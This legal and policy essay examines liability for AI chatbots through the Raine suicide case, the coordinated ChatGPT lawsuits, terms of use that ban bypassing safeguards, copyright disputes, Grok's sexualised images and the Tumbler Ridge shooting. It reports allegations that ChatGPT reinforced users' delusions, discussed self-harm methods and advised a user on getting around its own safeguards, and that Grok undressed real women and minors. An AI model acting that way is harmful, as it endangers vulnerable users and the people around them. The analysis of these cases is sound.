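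The last score complicates both sides' arguments. OpenAI could cite it as evidence that its system didn't detect the final danger, while the parents could cite it as evidence that the system was defective. But the parents also need to show that the same system was good enough to reveal Adam's condition. Both of their claims can be true if the filter worked tolerably well on text but failed on a picture that made sense only in context. The parents point out that OpenAI advertised accuracy of up to 99.8% in detecting self-harm content, but a high score on a test set would be weak evidence of how well a filter uses months of earlier conversation.

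The log is better evidence that OpenAI could have known about Adam than that anyone there did. In the passages on monitoring, his parents describe automated scores and don't allege that any employee read his messages at the time. They also write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests that OpenAI didn't run one on his chats.

How much this matters depends on the claim. The parents don't have to prove that OpenAI knew of the danger for a strict liability claim about design. For the strict liability claim about warnings, the danger must have been known or knowable when OpenAI distributed the product. To win punitive damages, they have to show that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety. The amended complaint puts more weight on this last kind of accusation, and TIME reports that the family's lawyers will have to prove that the company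 knew of the risks and disregarded them. A score that nobody read is weak evidence of conscious disregard. The changes to the Model Spec are stronger evidence because people wrote and approved them, though a jury would still have to decide what those people understood about the risk.

The February 2025 Model Spec, with its example about self-harm instructions, came out two months before Adam died. The blog post about long conversations and OpenAI's safety document for its next model, GPT-5, both came out four months after his death. According to the parents, the safety document shows GPT-4o scoring 100% on self-harm instructions in single-question tests but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. These results are good evidence that GPT-4o had a weakness, but they don't establish that OpenAI had measured it by April, when Adam died. The company did write, however, that it had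 learned about the problem "over time".

### What OpenAI could have done instead

A company's knowledge makes it responsible only if it could have acted on that knowledge. The parents argue that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, alerted Adam's parents or required that he be redirected to human help. They point out that ChatGPT refused to supply the full text of a copyrighted book, and that its image generator refused to draw a public figure when Adam asked.

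These examples show that OpenAI could build firm refusals, but not that it could easily recognise every dangerous request about self-harm. Recognising those requests depends much more on context than recognising a request for a named book. In both examples the chatbot declined one request without ending the conversation, and in the picture example it offered to help with something else. The examples are therefore stronger evidence that ChatGPT could have kept refusing to discuss methods than that it should have ended the conversation with Adam.

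Ending the conversation might hurt some users, particularly those with nobody else to talk to. A group of clinicians proposed a middle course in a September 2025 open letter, which the parents cite. As soon as a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot would say that it wasn't human and couldn't provide the support they needed, and direct them to someone they trusted or to the 988 line. OpenAI says it gave similar referrals, but the clinicians also wanted the chatbot to say outright that it couldn't provide that support itself. How well either approach works depends on what users do next, which a count of messages doesn't measure.

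### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding, which the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) names *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The suits came from several counties, including Los Angeles, Alameda and San Diego. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that the court found common questions of law and fact.

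The facts of the suits also differ in ways that matter for the misuse defence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion for coordination, which it rightly calls a partisan presentation. The motion discussed eight of the suits. Five were over deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Only two of the eight involved minors, so OpenAI's argument about parental consent would be irrelevant to the other six.

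Some plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). It is hard to see which safeguard such a user would have bypassed, since someone who talks at length about a false belief he sincerely holds hasn't disguised anything. Even if OpenAI proved that Adam deliberately misled the chatbot, that would help it little against a user who said what he believed.

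The proceeding has kept growing. In March 2026, OpenAI said the court would assign a coordination judge within days and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file new cases. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Late in the year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

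No ruling on the misuse defence appears to have been reported by early December 2026. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq from around mid-2026, the court in *Raine* had not resolved whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death. The suit against Character Technologies settled before the court reached the merits, so it produced no ruling on the defence either.

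### Two deaths and two courts

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate has a case in state court. In December 2025 Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in federal court, claiming that the company had designed ChatGPT in a way that fed his delusions and led to violence, according to Courthouse News.

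OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because it overlapped with the state one. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Federal courts give way to a similar state case only in exceptional circumstances (Daily Journal, 2026), and Seeborg doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. The state case is mainly about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case about whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, accurately lists the order as the denial of a motion to dismiss, but the order was about which court should hear the dispute. Seeborg did not rule on the allegations or on whether Soelberg had misused ChatGPT.

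If both cases reach trial, the same chat logs could have different effects in each. Evidence that Soelberg ignored warnings might reduce what his estate recovers. His mother did nothing that OpenAI could call misuse, so in her case the company would have to rely entirely on her son's conduct. If the logs showed that he had become dangerous to someone else, her estate could use them to argue that OpenAI should have noticed.

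## What terms of use can and cannot shift

OpenAI relied on its terms of use when it accused Adam Raine of breaking its rules. A company can use such a contract to decide who bears a loss, for example by capping the damages a user may recover. It can also use the contract to tell users what they may not do, or to give itself grounds to close an account or go to court. A term that fails completely at one of these purposes may work well for another.

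### What users accept

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" on its services. OpenAI's agreement for business customers contains the same phrase, and Google's and Anthropic's usage policies include comparable bans.

OpenAI supplies its services to individuals "as is", with no promise that they will be accurate or free of errors, and users accept its outputs at their "sole risk". It caps its total liability to a user at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Somebody who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240.

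Most of this is normal for the industry. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) covers the terms of 86 products, collected between January and May 2025. In the table below, an *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses.

| Term | Share of 86 products | OpenAI's terms for individuals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 98% | Yes |
| Excludes negligence claims | 85% | Outputs at the user's "sole risk" |
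| Caps or fixes damages | 84% | 12 months' fees or $100 |
| User indemnifies provider | 87% | Only businesses and organisations |
| Provider indemnifies user for copyright claims | 2% | No |
| Requires arbitration of users' claims | 55% | Yes, with 30 days to opt out |

Terms of use vary between providers. Adobe capped damages for its Firefly image generator at $100 or three months' payments. Anthropic told people that they used Claude "solely at your own risk". Microsoft was more generous in letting the law of a user's home state govern claims about Copilot, while most providers chose the law of a place that suited them. But Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* reports that Microsoft also makes users responsible for how they use Copilot's outputs.

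Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms that OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection offered to businesses building on their models. All five supplied their services "as is" and excluded liability for most kinds of damages. Anthropic's indemnity was the widest and required a business to cover essentially any claim related to its access, even if the business had followed every rule. OpenAI's 2026 terms put a similarly broad duty on organisations but exempt individuals.

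Companies have since extended these terms to software that acts for the user. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what its personal agents, called Dots, do and share on their behalf, including purchases, and require users to supervise the agents in a way that suits the task. Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge told Barry that disclaimers assume a tool whose operator controls its output, and that this assumption fails for agents. OpenAI could fairly reply that the user decides which accounts an agent can access. That reply is good if the agent buys the wrong shoes with a card the user gave it, but weaker if the agent makes a mistake too quickly for anyone to stop. The terms make the user responsible in both cases, even if the user hasn't bypassed any safeguard.

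### Limits on moving the loss

A contract can't shift a loss onto someone who never entered into it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains that most American courts will hold users to online terms if the site gives reasonable notice of them through a conspicuous link. Lemley, a law professor, considers this standard far too lenient, but the main chatbots generally meet it. Downloadable models, however, are often re-uploaded by people who don't require anyone to accept the terms. Someone who gets such a copy and removes its refusal behavior may owe the developer no contractual duty.

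Minors can often cancel, or *disaffirm*, a contract. California lets them disaffirm most agreements until a reasonable time after they turn 18. But in 2012 a federal court in Illinois refused to let teenagers escape the choice of court in Facebook's terms while they kept using the site. OpenAI requires minors to have a parent's permission to use its service, but giving permission does not obviously bind the parent to the terms. A company that lost its damages cap because a teenager disaffirmed the contract could still offer the chat log as evidence that the teenager had seen a refusal.

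Section 1668 of California's Civil Code also gives adults some protection. It invalidates contracts that excuse people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury to others or violations of law. In April 2025 the California Supreme Court held, in a dispute between two food companies, that the section also covers clauses that merely limit damages for wilful injury. OpenAI therefore couldn't rely on its $100 cap against a user who proved that the company had harmed them on purpose.

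Carelessness is much more common than deliberate harm, and the law on it is less clear. When Hugo Tunkl entered a Los Angeles hospital, he signed a form releasing it from liability for negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce the form. It considered whether the business was suitable for public regulation, offered an important service to anyone who came, and had much more bargaining power than its customers. It also considered whether customers had to accept a standard form with no option to pay more for protection against negligence, and whether they placed themselves under the business's control. A release can be invalid even if only some of these conditions are met.

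A chatbot company clearly meets some of these conditions. It offers the general public a standard contract, with no option to pay more to remove the negligence clause. The hardest condition to meet is the importance of the service. California courts have usually enforced releases for gyms and other recreation, and a chatbot that suggests recipes seems closer to a gym than to a hospital. A court might see it differently if the company encouraged people to ask the chatbot about their medical problems.

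Newman and Sawicki are less hopeful for users in the United States as a whole, since they find courts increasingly willing to enforce waivers of negligence claims. Even an invalid waiver can discourage injured people from suing if they don't know it is invalid. But these clauses matter less if a court treats the chatbot as a product. California doesn't generally let makers contract out of strict liability for injuries from defective products, and the new European directive forbids such exclusions.

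None of these clauses binds a third party whom the user harms. If the third party wins damages from the company, the company's only contractual recourse is to seek reimbursement from the user under an indemnity clause. Of the 75 products whose terms required users to indemnify the company, 85% listed breach of the terms as a trigger and 80% listed use of the service. Where use is a trigger, the company wouldn't have to show that the user bypassed a safeguard or knew one existed.

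Newman and Sawicki worry most about copyright. They accept that it may be unfair to hold a provider responsible when a user deliberately evades its guardrails against infringement, but the indemnities cover much more than those cases. Many providers also make users promise not to infringe anyone's rights, which is hard to guarantee because nobody can predict exactly what a model will produce.

A user's indemnity to the company is worth only what the user can pay. If a victim wins $1 million from the company and the user has $20,000, the company still bears at least $980,000 of the loss, even if it has strong evidence that the user acted deliberately.

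### Notice that hardly anyone reads

Terms of use are poor evidence that a particular person knew about a limit. Newman and Sawicki cite a large study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms. Users who never open the terms may still be bound by them, but a jury would have little reason to infer from the contract that they knew the rule against bypassing safeguards. A refusal during a conversation is far better evidence, because the user has to scroll past it to continue.

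The chatbot's behaviour can also contradict the contract. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though the developers' terms forbade such uses. A person who asks about a rash and gets a helpful answer is unlikely to have seen the prohibition and will naturally assume the question was allowed.

Of the 86 products, 47 also had terms that the provider could change without any meaningful notice. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that materially harm users, but its other changes take effect once it posts them.

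### Grounds to ban and grounds to sue

Terms work best when the company can enforce them itself. OpenAI may suspend a user who breaks its rules, or whose use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. It doesn't have to prove intent to a court or calculate what the violation cost.

Developers sue users much less often than they suspend accounts. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that model developers had suspended accounts but had never sought money damages or a court order to enforce their terms. That December, Microsoft sued a group for using stolen customer keys to get past the safeguards on its image generator, but it relied mainly on hacking law and related statutes. This fits the general pattern that companies have a stronger case when someone uses a stolen login than when someone gets past safeguards with a clever prompt.

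Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. A copyright owner can let people copy a work on certain conditions and sue those who break them. But copyright protects human authorship, and an automated process largely produces both a model's outputs and its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. If the developer owns no copyright in either, it can't sue users for copyright infringement when they break its terms.

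The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but it might then run into *preemption*. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Courts disagree about when a contract does this:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, because it doesn't bind anybody else.
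- In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had broken its terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court thought it was trying to control copying by contract.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup held that X couldn't use its terms to build a private copyright system around posts that its users owned.

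This argument is strongest against terms that forbid training a competing model on a chatbot's outputs. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that rules about responsible use have a better chance of surviving it, since a ban on impersonating people or writing malicious code protects interests other than control over copying. They imagine OpenAI suing a group that used ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign, and think the purpose of the posts might be enough to save the claim.

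A ban on bypassing safeguards is even further from copyright, because it concerns what people do to the service, not what they do with the text afterwards. Preemption therefore seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to enforcing it. Damages are a bigger problem. Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot to write a scam email, and a pensioner loses her savings. The user has broken the contract, but the provider may have lost only a few cents' worth of computing. The pensioner suffered the real loss but isn't a party to the contract.

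Developers have another reason to hesitate to enforce their terms. Many trained their models on pages from websites whose own terms may have forbidden it, so a ruling that online terms are easy to enforce could be used against them. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should prohibit harmful uses by statute instead of relying on companies' terms.

### An indemnity that depends on the filters

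Safeguards have a clearer contractual effect when the provider promises something in return for their use. OpenAI will generally cover the claim if a copyright owner sues one of its API or enterprise customers over an output. Its service terms exclude cases where the customer, or anyone using the customer's product, "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the filters, safety features or restrictions OpenAI provided. Since 2023, Microsoft has attached a similar condition to its promise to defend commercial customers.

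The clause's three verbs cover very different conduct. Disabling a filter is a deliberate act that probably leaves a record. Ignoring a feature suggests that somebody noticed it. But a customer can fail to use a filter just by never finding the setting. OpenAI can refuse payment in all three cases without evidence of bad intent.

Suppose a small firm builds an illustration app on OpenAI's models and leaves every filter on. A user gets around a filter and produces a close copy of a famous cartoon, and the cartoon's owner sues the firm. OpenAI could argue that the user "ignored" a restriction. If that argument succeeded, the firm would lose its protection because of something its user did. The firm might reply that someone who works hard to defeat a filter has not ignored it. Either reading is possible, and the firm could face legal fees to settle the question.

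This is still a more defensible way to shift responsibility than most of the clauses above. The parties are businesses, which can be expected to read a contract, and the customer often controls the settings. The condition also gives customers a reason to keep the filters on, so it may prevent some infringement as well as settle who pays for it. But the promise covers only intellectual-property claims, so it doesn't protect a customer whose user hurts someone. Nor does it cover people who use ChatGPT under the terms for individuals.

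### Did *The New York Times* hack ChatGPT?

Companies also point to a user's conduct when the person complaining has no contract with them, or when the contract is irrelevant to the complaint. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and gave the court examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. In February 2024, OpenAI responded that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products. It said the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that violated its terms. The *Times* replied that it had only been looking for evidence of copying.

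OpenAI's accusation has some force on whether ChatGPT replaces newspaper subscriptions. If a reader needs thousands of attempts to get an article out of ChatGPT, few people will cancel their subscriptions and read the *Times* that way. The newspaper's examples would then show what the model could produce after many attempts, not what ordinary users saw.

But the accusation doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI copied the articles to train its models. A long passage that matches an article word for word is evidence that the model learned from that article, whoever typed the prompt. Here the effort to get past the safeguards exposed evidence about the company's own conduct, and that evidence remains valid even if the effort was wrong.

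OpenAI didn't ask the court to dismiss the *Times*'s case because of the alleged hacking. It used the allegation mainly to cast doubt on the *Times*'s examples. In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed some lesser claims but let the main copyright claims go ahead, without deciding whether the *Times* had done anything wrong.

### Song lyrics in Munich

A German court has ruled on whether users are responsible for the output they prompt. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. According to a case summary by the law firm CMS, OpenAI argued that users were responsible for any infringement because its models generate text in response to prompts.

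On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for the song lyrics its models produced. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives the court's reasons in English. The court found that simple prompts had produced the lyrics, and that OpenAI, not its users, had trained the models on those lyrics and was responsible for the models' design and for what they had memorised.

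The court left room for the defence in other cases. It asked who controlled the infringing act and accepted that users can take control by provoking an output, but it did not consider a plain question to be provocation. If the outputs in the *Times* case took thousands of deceptive prompts, as OpenAI claims, the same test might well favour the company. A record of circumvention would then help to show that the user had taken control.

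Even that would answer only part of GEMA's claim. The court also held that the models contained copies of the lyrics because they had memorised them (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). Users' prompts did not create those copies. The ruling isn't final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the case as pending before a higher court in mid-2026.

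The same court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno, which must pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The court found infringement both in the model and in its outputs. Suno's own bypassing of someone else's safeguard also counted against it. The court found that the company had got around download restrictions to take songs from YouTube, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

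### A false accusation in Georgia

OpenAI had more success with warnings in a defamation case. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. The first response was that it couldn't open the link. When he tried again, it produced a fabricated summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and he sued OpenAI.

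Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because she found that a reasonable person in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. OpenAI's terms and the ChatGPT interface warned that ChatGPT could be wrong, and ChatGPT had just told Riehl that it couldn't read the document. Riehl soon confirmed that the accusation was false and never published it.

Walters had not agreed to anything through Riehl's account, so the disclaimers couldn't take away his right to sue. They worked because defamation depends partly on how the reader understands the words, which a warning can change. But someone who gets a chemical recipe from a chatbot can use it whether or not the page says that answers may contain mistakes.

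The decision offers only limited support for relying on disclaimers. OpenAI would have won without them, because Cason also found that Walters hadn't shown that the company was at fault or that he had suffered any damage. The case would be much harder if a reader believed a similar accusation and fired somebody because of it, especially if the only warning was small print under the chat box.

### Grok's images and a lawsuit in Texas

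Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Some of the images showed minors. X responded by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

The warning was quite good as notice because it was public and specific, and it gave X a clear basis for banning people. But the women in the photographs had not typed the prompts, and a threat to punish users afterwards left Grok able to make the images. X then limited image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers, saying this would help hold abusers accountable. A payment record can help identify who made an image, but it doesn't stop a subscriber from making one.

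The warnings didn't satisfy regulators. Authorities in Britain and California opened investigations, and in mid-January X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. To the extent that these measures worked, they addressed the complaint in a way the warnings could not.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued Grok's developer, xAI, in New York that month over sexualised images of her. The company, which Musk founded, sued her in Texas. It alleged that her lawsuit broke its terms of service, which required such disputes to go to courts in Texas, but it didn't accuse her of making the images.

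Requiring users to sue in a particular court may be a stronger use of a contract than blaming a user for a prompt. Newman and Sawicki cite a study of 658 reported decisions in which federal courts enforced forum-selection clauses 88% of the time. St. Clair's best answer is that her claim has little to do with her own use of the service, since other people could have made the same images even if she had never opened an account. If xAI prevailed, a victim with an account would have to sue in Texas, while one without an account could choose another court. A ruling either way on the clause would not decide who was responsible for the images.

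## Whether warnings and weak barriers deter

X's public warning to Grok's users may have deterred some of them, even though the chatbot could still make the images. Deterrence is the strongest argument for safeguards that mainly prove intent. People may behave differently once they can't claim ignorance of a rule or think they might be caught. The share of misusers a safeguard stops includes the people it deters, so a barrier that is easy to get past still prevents harm if enough people give up.

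### Removing excuses

The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish catalogued ways to prevent crime by changing the situations in which people offend rather than reforming offenders. POP Center's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* sets out their list in five groups. Four groups cover ways to make crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less provoked, and the fifth, added later, covers ways to remove excuses for it.

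Many people who break a rule still want to think of themselves as decent, which is easier if they can believe the rule was unclear or didn't apply to them. A driver who blocks a farm gate can tell himself that nobody minds. A "No Parking" sign doesn't stop the car, but it makes that harder to believe. The list includes the sign as an example of posting instructions and a rental agreement as an example of setting rules. The Victorian Government's version of the list describes another technique, alerting conscience, as reminding people about unacceptable behaviour.

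A chatbot's terms of use set rules, and its refusals serve as posted instructions. The refusals should work better because they appear while the user is deciding whether to continue. But removing excuses only affects people who want an excuse, and someone planning to rob pensioners doesn't need one. A higher risk of getting caught might still deter that person, if the risk is real and they know about it.

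### Warnings at the entrance

Some of the best evidence comes from *honeypots*, fake websites or computers that researchers set up to observe the people who try to use them. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard and colleagues, 2022) describes a honeypot site that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime-prevention programmes, the pornography stood in for child sexual exploitation material, which the researchers couldn't use for legal and ethical reasons.

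In one experiment, 419 people looking for a website were randomly assigned to five groups. The control group went straight to the landing page, while each of the others first saw a warning that the material could harm viewers, that it could harm victims, that police could trace IP addresses, or that the material might be illegal. In the control group, 27% left without trying to enter, compared with 38% to 52% in the warned groups. The warnings about tracing and illegality worked best.

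The groups were small, so the weaker results could be due to chance. The least effective warning beat no warning by 11 percentage points, or about one and a half standard errors. The most effective beat no warning by 25 points, or nearly four standard errors, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* reports a related experiment with 528 men aged 18 to 32. A fake site offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Some of the men first saw a text warning, with or without an animation, that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal. In another honeypot experiment, with 474 men aged 18 to 30, some warnings threatened consequences and others encouraged the men to seek help.

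| Fake site | Tried to enter, no warning | Tried to enter, warned | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal", 419 people | 73% | 48–62% | 15–34% |
| Image sharing, 528 men | 60% | 43% (one of two warnings) | 28% |
| "Barely legal", 474 men | about 75% | 35–47% | 37–53% |

These are large effects for short on-screen warnings. The hypothetical Safeguard A stopped only 5 of 100 misusers. If it deterred people as well as these warnings did, it would stop between 15 and 53.

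I don't expect most chatbot safeguards to do that well. Each experiment measured whether people tried to enter one site, and those who turned back could have searched for another. The visitors had also put in very little effort, so the results apply best to casual users, who are mildly curious and lose almost nothing by giving up, and to impulsive users, who act on a passing urge. The percentages don't separate these two groups, although a warning may affect them differently. A casual user may weigh the risk of prosecution, while an impulsive one may only need an interruption long enough for the urge to fade.

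### Warnings after a break-in

Computer intruders are a harder test of warnings, because they have already made an effort to break in. For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), Maimon, Alper and colleagues set up 86 computers for people to attack in one experiment and 502 in another. Some computers displayed a warning banner once an intruder had broken in, and the rest didn't. The experiments recorded 1,058 and 3,768 intrusions, respectively.

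The banner shortened intrusions, but it didn't reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately. Criminologists call it *restrictive deterrence* when offenders carry on but do less. The effect on repeated intrusions was weaker on computers with a lot of bandwidth, perhaps because those machines were more useful to intruders.

A shorter intrusion isn't always less harmful, since an intruder can copy a password file in seconds. Later research therefore examined what intruders did. In *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) tested whether a surveillance message changed how likely intruders were to enter commands, and presented the results as further evidence of restrictive deterrence.

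*Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* (2017) describes another, less encouraging follow-up, in which Testa, Maimon and colleagues looked for commands that intruders use to move around a system or change who may open its files. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, a warning banner had no statistically significant effect on the probability of either. It also had no effect on navigation where intruders had administrative credentials, which give the most control over a machine. Intruders with those credentials had more to gain by staying, though this doesn't prove that they were especially determined.

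A chatbot's refusal is closer to Prichard's warnings than to Maimon's banner, because it comes before the user has obtained anything. But the user can try again within seconds. A refusal such as "I can't answer that" removes an excuse but doesn't make misuse seem riskier, because it contains no hint that anyone might review the conversation.

### What follows a detected attempt

Better detection adds little to deterrence if the company rarely acts on what it detects, because a misuser's risk depends on both the chance of being noticed and the chance that the company then responds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company detects half of all attempts but acts on only one in fifty of those. Each attempt then carries a 1% risk of any consequence. Perfect detection would raise this only to 2%, while acting on half of the detected attempts would raise it to 25%.

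OpenAI does act against some misusers. In October 2026, it announced bans on accounts behind two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America and used ChatGPT to create supposedly leaked documents. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets.

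The Russian operators had already ignored OpenAI's rule against access from Russia. The bans also came late. The Iranian articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, the month of OpenAI's announcement.

Losing an account was probably a minor setback for these operators. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Local employees, who apparently didn't know who they worked for, produced much of the published research. OpenAI shared information with the authorities, but it did not identify who ran the Iranian campaign, and a foreign court would struggle to punish anyone working in Iran or Russia.

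A banned group can also move to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an influence operation that Anthropic had disrupted to the actor behind one that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published its findings. Sharing such findings won't deter professional propagandists much, but it can make each new account less useful to them by helping companies recognise who is behind it.

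Publicly exposing misuse doesn't always deter it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for insulting comments about the Chinese dissident Li Ying, although the company's previous report had already exposed similar harassment of him. This time the models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li, which prevented the misuse at least on ChatGPT. It's harder to know how often exposure does work, because people who decide not to try don't show up among the accounts OpenAI bans.

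### The account OpenAI had already banned

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. Two of the victims were family members, and the others were five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school.

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another and kept using the service, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ban came after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to alert the police and decided against it, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) recounts from earlier press reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the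 company had not told the police about the account.

Survivors and relatives have filed 37 claims against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

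British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. It alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police, and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases these allegations on what whistleblowers told *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

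OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the claims. In September it argued that courts in British Columbia should hear them (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also filed a motion arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. A less redacted version of that motion became public on 7 December (IT之家, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026).

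In the motion, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. So many refusals suggest that they didn't deter her, because she kept sending prompts that ChatGPT refused. The total also suggests that she was an unusual user but, like the count of referrals in Adam Raine's case, it doesn't measure how many dangerous prompts ChatGPT answered. The magazine *Mother Jones* has reported that the chatbot advised her on getting around its safeguards.

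The plaintiffs allege that updates in the autumn of 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave her a series of "safe completions", answers that help only as far as the model classifies as safe. It says she then wrote that she disliked the newer version and would use another AI, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. If so, restrictive answers probably drove away a very persistent user, which supports OpenAI's account of the updates. But they didn't prevent the attack, and she had said she would go to another chatbot.

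### Deciding when to call the police

OpenAI denies that it has the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". Its position has some merit, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions before deciding whether to break confidentiality, while a company with millions of users mostly sees text from strangers, much of it fiction, anger or dark humour.

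Reporting everyone who writes about violence would also overwhelm the police. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year over violent content, and 10 of those users later attack somebody. Reporting all 10,000 accounts would produce 999 false alarms for every real attacker. If trained reviewers could narrow the list to 200 accounts that included 8 of the 10 attackers, there would be 24 false alarms for each real attacker, and the police could plausibly look into every report. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether reviewers could choose that well.

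If British Columbia's allegation is true, the objection about false alarms is much weaker in this case, because OpenAI's own reviewers had flagged Van Rootselaar's account and recommended a report. A report might not have saved anyone, since the police might have visited her and found no grounds to act. But a ban alone left her free to open a second account and did nothing about the danger she posed offline.

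The psychotherapist comparison will be harder for OpenAI to reject when chats identify a target. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman suing as Jane Doe says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She alleges that it later failed to suspend his access or warn anyone named in his chat logs.

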